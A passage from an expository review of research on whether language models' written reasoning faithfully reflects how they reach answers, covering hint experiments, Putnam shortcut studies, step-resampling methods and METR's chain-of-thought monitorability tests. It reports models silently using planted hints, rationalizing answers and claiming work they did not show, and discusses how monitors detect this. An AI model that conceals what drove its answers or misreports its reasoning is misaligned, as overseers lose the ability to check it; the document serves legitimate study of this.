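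Wang and colleagues paired faithful and unfaithful solutions to the same question, divided each into five stages, and looked for the words that best distinguished the hidden states of the faithful solutions from those of the unfaithful ones. These included "text", "provided" and "assess". VERITAS measures how closely the hidden states of a new solution match these words, at which layers and stages, and how the match changes. A simple classifier predicts from these measurements whether the solution is faithful.

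The table gives results for AQuA, the algebra dataset of the five. Each score is the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful solutions, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | With Qwen3 4B | With Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| VERITAS | 0.765 | 0.720 |
| Simple probe on the end of the steps | 0.730 | 0.677 |
| A small language model as judge | 0.673 | 0.536 |

VERITAS did best, though on this set it beat a simple probe by only about four points. The judges had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a stronger judge might have done better.

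A more serious limitation of the hidden states is that most of them did not come from the model that wrote the solution. Four models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the solutions in the AQuA set. Wang and colleagues fed the finished text to Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 and recorded those models' hidden states as they processed it. The states came from the model that wrote the solution only when Llama 3.1 processed its own solutions.

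When a model reads another model's solution, its hidden states can show how the text affects it, but not how the other model reached its answer. The text's effect may be enough to predict the labels. On AQuA, experts assigned the labels after reading the solutions. On another of the five datasets, each question contained a misleading hint, and a solution that followed the hint counted as faithful if it acknowledged doing so. Any model that has processed the text has information about whether the text mentions the hint. VERITAS may therefore be a useful detector, but these tests don't establish that it compares the steps with the computation behind them. To make that comparison, it would need to run on the model that wrote each solution.

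### How much each step changes the outcome

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, did use the model that wrote the steps, and they needed neither its hidden states nor any edits to the text. They restarted it after every step of a solution, sampled 50 continuations, and counted how many ended in the original answer. The importance of a step is then

importance = chance of the original answer after the step − chance before it

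With 50 samples, the standard error of one such difference can reach 10 percentage points. Du and colleagues therefore looked for lasting shifts across many restarts, and called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it had changed the chance by more than 10 points.

In one solution to a geometry problem, the model wrote twice, in almost the same words, that it might have made a mistake. The first time, it wrote that it might have misread the problem, and the probability of its final answer did not change. The second time, it wrote that the coordinates of one point might be wrong and found a sign error, which raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

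Du and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 180 problems, from grade-school questions to AIME. Consequential steps were rare, at about 2% of steps for the smallest model in its ordinary mode. Nearly all the AIME solutions had at least one, while solutions to easier problems had them less often. This agrees with the contrast Boppana and colleagues found between easy and hard questions using different methods and models.

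When the smallest model answered correctly in its ordinary mode, the steps most likely to be consequential were those in which it checked itself or dealt with uncertainty, although it wrote fewer of these than in its reasoning mode. When it answered incorrectly, the steps most likely to be consequential were those that stated the final answer. Du and colleagues suggest that the model often made up a wrong answer at the very end instead of building towards it.

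They then tested whether other models could identify the consequential steps by reading. Untrained judges did poorly. Models trained for the task reached about half the best attainable score on solutions with wrong answers, but only 10% to 20% of it on solutions with right answers. The best attainable score is less than perfect because the measurements of importance are uncertain. Reading therefore works worst on solutions with right answers, which include every false positive. A marker may be certain that a line is false and still have no good way to tell from the text whether it affected the answer.

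Restarting the model after the false line could help with that, as it could for Minerva's geometric mean solution. Du and colleagues have released their continuations but did not check whether the steps were true. Someone could check the solutions for false lines and measure how the chance of the right answer changed after each one.

However, a step can score zero and still be logically necessary, as Du and colleagues point out. If a model always adds the numbers from 1 to 10 by writing five pairs that each sum to 11, and always reaches 55, every line scores zero, even if the model could not have found the sum without writing those lines. With the smallest model's reasoning mode switched on, the share of responses that were likely to end in the right answer from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues conclude that the model had effectively solved these problems before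 it began its response. But their continuations still contained all the remaining steps, whereas Boppana and colleagues' forced answers left them out.

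## What a written solution is evidence for

Sound steps prove that an answer is right, however the model found it. They are weaker evidence of how the model computed the answer, because a model may write equally good steps for an answer it reached another way.

### How much a reader learns from the steps

Suppose a model gives a right answer and could have reached it in one of two ways. It may have derived the answer through its written steps, or it may have recalled the answer and written steps to go with it. For illustration, suppose the steps are sound 90% of the time when the model derived the answer and 60% of the time when it recalled it. By Bayes' rule,

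odds of derivation after reading = odds before reading × (chance of such steps if derived ÷ chance if recalled)

If a reader first thinks derivation and recall are equally likely, finding every step sound raises the odds of derivation to 0.9/0.6, or 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 60%. The reader is then only slightly more confident that the model used those steps to reach its answer.

Flawed steps change the odds more. They appear with 10% of derived answers and 40% of recalled ones, so even odds that the answer was derived fall to 1 to 4, a probability of 20%.

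| Chance of derivation before reading | After sound steps | After flawed steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 3% |
| 50% | 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 93% | 69% |

With these numbers, the starting estimate of how likely the model was to need to work out the answer matters more than the quality of the written steps. A flawed solution has a 69% chance of recording a derivation if the model almost certainly had to work out the answer, compared with 14% for a sound solution if the model could probably produce the answer without deriving it.

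Some flaws are better evidence than others of whether the model derived its answer or recalled it. A missing condition may be about equally common in derived and recalled solutions, in which case it isn't evidence for either. Miracle steps should be much more common when the model already has the answer. If they appeared in 1% of derived solutions and 10% of recalled ones, finding one would lower the probability that the solution was derived from 50% to about 9%.

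Training can change these rates too. If a reward for sound steps taught the model to write them for 90% of its recalled answers, sound steps would be equally common in both cases, so a reader would learn nothing about where the answer came from by checking them.

Much of the disagreement about written reasoning is about these quantities. Critics point out that models write convincing steps for answers they reached another way, so sound steps are weak evidence that the model used them. Defenders reply that on hard tasks the model often has no other way to reach the answer, so the initial estimate of the probability that it used the steps should be high.

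### Hints that the steps omit

Researchers can test the critics' claim by planting another source for the answer and checking whether the steps mention it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position, but their steps never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for the choice. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, according to the review *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

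Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Solutions that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that a solution includes everything that influenced the answer.

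*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 openly available reasoning models and 498 questions. The acknowledgement rate varied from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted it better than its size. But the measurement is uncertain. Young also reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 solutions gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that suggested someone else's opinion, some of the classifiers agreed with each other little more often than chance. These disagreements are too small to explain the gap between the best and worst models, but they make small differences between models unreliable.

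A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the influence and suppress it in the answer. A simpler explanation is that a short answer leaves out most of the thinking. Either way, someone who sees only the answer has the less informative text.

When an answer is right, the written solution may be especially poor evidence of how the model reached it. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this holds more widely, a model that takes a right answer from its prompt will seldom acknowledge doing so.

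Angdembay and colleagues produced such cases in mathematics. They took problems that a model had just answered wrongly and asked them again with a hint such as "I think the answer is", followed by the right answer. They kept a solution if the model switched to that answer and its steps never mentioned the hint. Llama 3.1 8B produced 185 of these solutions. On one algebra problem, it first chose option E. Given the hint, it wrote a coherent derivation of the right option, B, and no reader could have told from the steps that the answer came from the hint.

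However, when the researchers sampled the problems again without the hint, the model solved 59% of them. It could therefore have reached many of the answers without help, and some of the derivations may have been real.

When the written steps do not mention a hint, the omission also does not show how the hint affected the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that such an omission does not by itself prove that the steps are unfaithful. They also found that unmentioned hints can affect the answer through the written steps. *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests that each time the model chooses which consideration to bring in next, the hint tilts the choice slightly towards one answer. The answer would then depend on the steps, but a reader would not learn why the model chose them.

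### Shortcuts on problems without hints

Hints are artificial, so Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. In one experiment, they asked models pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no to both. It compared the hemispheres for the first question, but for the second it argued that places on different continents cannot meaningfully be south of each other. Depending on the model, 0.04% to 13.5% of the pairs were unfaithful by the team's criteria. Earlier versions of the study reported 3.2% to 19.6%, before the team removed more of the ambiguous questions.

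At least one answer in each of these pairs is wrong. The team's second experiment examined right answers, using 215 problems from the Putnam, a very hard competition for American undergraduates. It left out questions with easily guessed answers, such as yes or no, and tested six models as follows:

1. Keep only the solutions with right final answers.
2. Identify the critical steps, which are those that the written argument needs in order to reach the answer.
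3. Have Claude 3.7 Sonnet answer eight yes-or-no questions about each critical step, to determine whether it was plainly illogical and whether the solution ever acknowledged this.
4. Read every solution in which a step met all eight criteria.

Arcuschin and colleagues describe the inference as a proof by contradiction. If the written steps were faithful, the answer would have depended on the critical step. But that step doesn't support the answer, and strong models classify it as invalid when prompted about it in a separate conversation. The researchers conclude that something else led to the answer.

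One problem is to find all positive integers n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers a, b and c. The only such n is 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for n = 1, then tried a = 1 and b = 2 with n = 2. This failed because the left-hand side is 14, which is not a multiple of 4. The model then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for any n ≥ 2.

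The model's solution contains none of the short argument it needs. For n = 2, a square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 3, so the equation can hold only if a and c are both multiples of 3. That makes 3b² a multiple of 9, so b is a multiple of 3 too. Dividing all three by 3 gives a smaller solution, whose numbers must also be multiples of 3, and whole numbers can't keep shrinking forever. For n ≥ 3, a similar argument shows that a, b and c must all be even.

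A model may recognize a step as illogical when asked about it and still have relied on it earlier, so Claude's later verdict on the step doesn't prove that its answer had another source. The remark about a careful examination is stronger evidence of unfaithfulness. Either the model examined the constraints internally and left the most important part of the work out of its steps, or it didn't examine them and the remark misdescribes what it did. The solution is unfaithful in both cases, though perhaps only in that sentence.

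The researchers checked for memorization with problems from the 2024 Putnam, which took place after the models' training data ended. The automatic judge flagged 17 solutions as shortcuts and the researchers confirmed 14 by hand, so the shortcuts do not require a memory of published solutions. When the models retried problems with confirmed shortcuts, they took a shortcut 65% of the time, compared with 18.8% overall. Shortcuts therefore cluster on particular problems, as they would if some answers were much easier to find than to prove. Reasoning models took fewer shortcuts than ordinary models from the same developers.

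Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written steps are more useful for discounting unreliable outputs than for certifying that an output is right. In the example above, written steps show the same asymmetry as evidence about the computation, since a flaw changes the odds by a factor of 4 and a sound solution changes them by a factor of only 1.5.

### The case against treating steps as an explanation

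Barez and colleagues argue that written steps alone cannot explain a model's answer. They published their first version, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), in July 2025, and they now set out four requirements for a faithful explanation:

- **Causal relevance.** Each step should matter to the conclusion, so that replacing it with its opposite would make a difference.
- **Causal dependence.** The conclusion should depend on the stated reasoning and not on some ulterior cause.
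- **Completeness.** The steps should include every cause that was critical to the conclusion.
- **Soundness.** The reasoning should meet the standards of the subject, such as logical correctness.

They do not expect the steps to describe every internal operation. A simplified account is enough if it gets the important causes right.

Barez and colleagues say that the fourth requirement, soundness, isn't strict, since a model can itself reason incorrectly, but they also call all four requirements jointly necessary. If soundness were necessary, every false positive would be unfaithful by definition, even one that accurately recorded two mistakes that cancelled out. We have to keep soundness and faithfulness separate to find out how often they occur together.

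The paper identifies three ways in which steps can fail:

| Failure | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalizing a biased answer | A user suggests 4, and the model invents a cosine of 0.8 to reach it | Add or remove the hint |
| Silent correction | The model gives the hypotenuse of a right triangle with sides 5 and 12 as 16, then uses 13 to find the perimeter | Read the steps |
| Hidden shortcut | The model adds 36 and 59 by one method and describes another | Examine the model's internal processing |

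Silent corrections are the only failure that an audit of false positives will reliably find, because their steps contradict each other. The other two failures can leave steps that look sound, so the Minerva audit would have missed many of them.

Barez and colleagues expect such failures to persist because of how transformers work. A model processes information along many paths at once, but its text follows a single line of argument and can describe only some of them. If several paths lead to the same answer, blocking one may not change the answer. This is a good reason to expect written steps to be incomplete, although much of the evidence comes from small models. It is a weaker reason to expect them to be false, because a model that both recalls that √144 is 12 and calculates it can truthfully write down only the calculation.

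The paper also examines how often researchers rely on written steps as explanations. GPT-4o classified 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought from excerpts, and 21.7% were found to make central claims that would fail if the steps were unfaithful. Among the papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did. In medicine, a sound explanation can be useful even if it isn't how the model reached its conclusion, because a doctor can check it against medical knowledge. But if the model copied its diagnosis from similar cases, the explanation would be a poor guide to when the model will fail.

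### When the model cannot do without its steps

The strongest reply begins with a limit on what a model can do without writing anything. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass can carry out only a limited number of operations that each depend on the one before. When processing a later token, the model can look up results from earlier tokens, but each layer can use only what lower layers produced there. A chain of dependent operations longer than the stack of layers must therefore pass through tokens the model has written. Nwadike and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, in an idealized setting, a transformer can simulate any computation if it is allowed to write as many steps as the computation takes.

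If a task needs such a chain, the written tokens must carry information that the answer depends on. But a person may not be able to read this information, since a model could in principle encode it, and the model may not describe its purpose honestly.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested whether this holds in practice in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It started from Anthropic's hint experiments and first removed a source of error. On multiple-choice questions, a model may switch to the right option by luck or on a better second attempt. When METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 questions twice without hints, the model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. If evaluators attribute every switch to the hint, they will count some switches as unfaithful that the hint didn't cause.

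METR's own test worked as follows:

1. The researchers collected 199 hard mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which are difficult to guess. For each model, they kept only those that it had failed in all of ten attempts.
2. They wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One gave the answer as the number of characters in a line of Latin plus 4,002, which is 4,056.
3. They asked the model to state what each clue pointed to with no written steps. If it was right at most 1% of the time, the clue required steps.
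4. They gave the model a problem with a clue and prompted it strongly to use the clue, because it otherwise tended to ignore it.
5. OpenAI's o3 read the steps and judged whether they were faithful.

Under a strict standard, the model had to acknowledge the clue in its steps, and models often failed to do so even when the clue was complex. Under a relaxed standard, the model only had to write out every major step in getting from the clue to the answer. Suppose the clue is 7 + 8 × 2 and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2 and then add 7. The claim about the dream is false, but the solution meets the relaxed standard because it includes the whole calculation.

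METR collected 21,272 solutions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B in which the clue was too complex to use without written steps. It found at most three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard, and the model may have solved those without the clue. People checked only the solutions that o3 had flagged, so they could have missed others. Even so, the results differ greatly from those with easy clues, where the models often omitted both the clue and the working.

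*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, a 2026 LessWrong post, replicates work by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who distinguish steps that rationalize an answer from steps that compute it. In the replication, which covered 11 models from six families, models often followed a simple hint to a wrong answer without acknowledging the hint. When the hint required computation, they did this only about as often as they chose that answer by chance. This supports METR's result on other models, but it doesn't show what happens when a model can reach a right answer by an easier route.

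METR then asked whether a reader could detect that a model had used a clue even when the steps didn't mention it. This time, o3 was given the problem, the steps and the answer, but not the clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the solutions that had used a clue and 96.2% of those that hadn't. When the clues were ones the models could understand without any steps, o3 still detected their use about 99% of the time.

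These rates would produce many false alarms if clue use were rare. Among 10,000 solutions of which 100 used a clue, the detector would flag about 99 of those, but also about 376 of the others, so only about one alarm in five would be correct. Detection may also have been easier in the test than in real use. Solutions with clues were for problems the model couldn't solve, while solutions without clues were for problems it could, so o3 may partly have recognized a failed attempt followed by an answer that didn't follow from it. METR acknowledges that the two groups came from different kinds of prompt.

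METR measured monitorability here, which is how well an observer can detect a given behaviour from the steps. Incomplete steps can still make the behaviour easy to detect. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than its earlier models' reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. METR's rates come from models released by mid-2025, so they may be too optimistic for the newest ones.

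### Whether necessity applies to false positives

METR's researchers measured how hard it was to extract the answer from the clue. For an ordinary problem, the corresponding measure is how hard it is to find the answer by any route, including recall and guesswork. That can be easy even when a proof is hard, so METR's result doesn't show that a model can't answer a hard mathematics problem in one pass, or that we can trust the steps it writes.

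A model needs written steps to prove some results, but may need few or none to find the answer. In the Putnam problem about 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ, for example, a proof must cover every n from 2 upwards, but a model can find the answer by noticing that n = 1 works, failing to find a solution for n = 2 and guessing that no larger n works. The inequality problems discussed earlier are similar, since setting all the variables equal often gives the right constant.

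False positives are also a biased sample of right answers. If a model needs a step and gets it wrong, the final answer will usually be wrong too, so the solution won't be a false positive. Suppose a model needed its steps for 900 of 1,000 right answers and could have given the other 100 without them. If 2% of the first group and 40% of the second have flawed steps, the groups contain 18 and 40 false positives. The second group then accounts for 10% of the right answers but 69% of the false positives. So a model could need its steps for most of its right answers even if it didn't need them for most of its false positives.

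Researchers could test this by treating each problem as METR treated its clues. They would ask the model for an immediate answer to each problem many times, keep the problems it almost never answered correctly, and look for false positives in its written solutions to those problems. If the necessity argument is right, nearly all of these false positives should contain a correction, a harmless error or a lucky mistake. Solutions like the one with seven empty headings before the answer 245 should be very rare. If they were common, that would be evidence against the argument, because the model would be reaching answers that required steps without writing any useful ones.

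Mang and colleagues' experiment with direct answers is the closest anyone has come. For most of the problems with miracle steps, the right answer was among the model's 64 most likely direct answers, as we would expect if the model can't make such jumps on problems where it needs the written steps. But it might not have picked the right answer from the 64 without writing steps. METR has a similar middle category, for clues where the model can propose the right answer but isn't confident of it. On such problems, the written steps may help the model choose between candidates. A failed trial with n = 2 could help in this way, even though it proves almost nothing.

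For the same reason, necessity gives the strongest grounds for trust when the answer requires a long calculation, such as counting the arrangements that meet several conditions. The model is unlikely to have recalled the answer if the problem is new, or to have guessed it if many answers are possible. A sound solution to such a problem probably records, at least in outline, how the model reached its answer. The starting estimate here might be 90% or more, so the steps can add little to it.

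### Automatic checks on right and wrong answers

A model can also give a wrong answer after correct steps. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examines models that first answer correctly and then switch to a wrong answer under repeated pressure. It counts how often the reasoning still reached the right conclusion when the model switched. These cases are easy to identify because the final answer contradicts the steps. When the steps and answer agree, a reader needs other evidence that the answer came from the steps.

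Angdembay and colleagues tested several candidates in their July 2026 paper, using human labels from FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of solutions to questions on algebra, logic, common misconceptions and biology. The annotators had labelled the solutions like this:

| Final answer | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 682 | 107 | 14% |
| Wrong | 281 | 233 | 45% |

Most of the unfaithful solutions had wrong answers, so knowing that an answer was wrong identified them at least as well as any of the automatic measures did. The measures were moderately good at identifying unfaithful solutions among those with right answers, but not detectably better than chance among those with wrong answers.

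The difference in faithfulness between right and wrong answers may be smaller than it appears. The annotators could probably see whether each answer was right, and may have been quicker to call the reasoning unfaithful when the answer was wrong. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), which uses computed measures instead of human labels, reports no consistent link between faithfulness and correctness. It does find that the model was less certain of an answer when that answer depended more on steps whose meaning did not support it.

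Among solutions with right answers, one measure on FaithCoT-Bench scored unfaithful reasoning higher than faithful reasoning. It removes each step in turn and records how much the probability of the answer changes, on the assumption that a larger change means more faithful reasoning. The average change was 0.23 for solutions that people had labelled faithful and 0.41 for those they had labelled unfaithful. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, whereas a rationalization written for one particular answer no longer supports that answer without the step. The faithful solutions may also have come from easier problems, where the model relied less on any single step. Under either explanation, how much the answer depends on the written steps is a poor measure of faithfulness when the answer is right.
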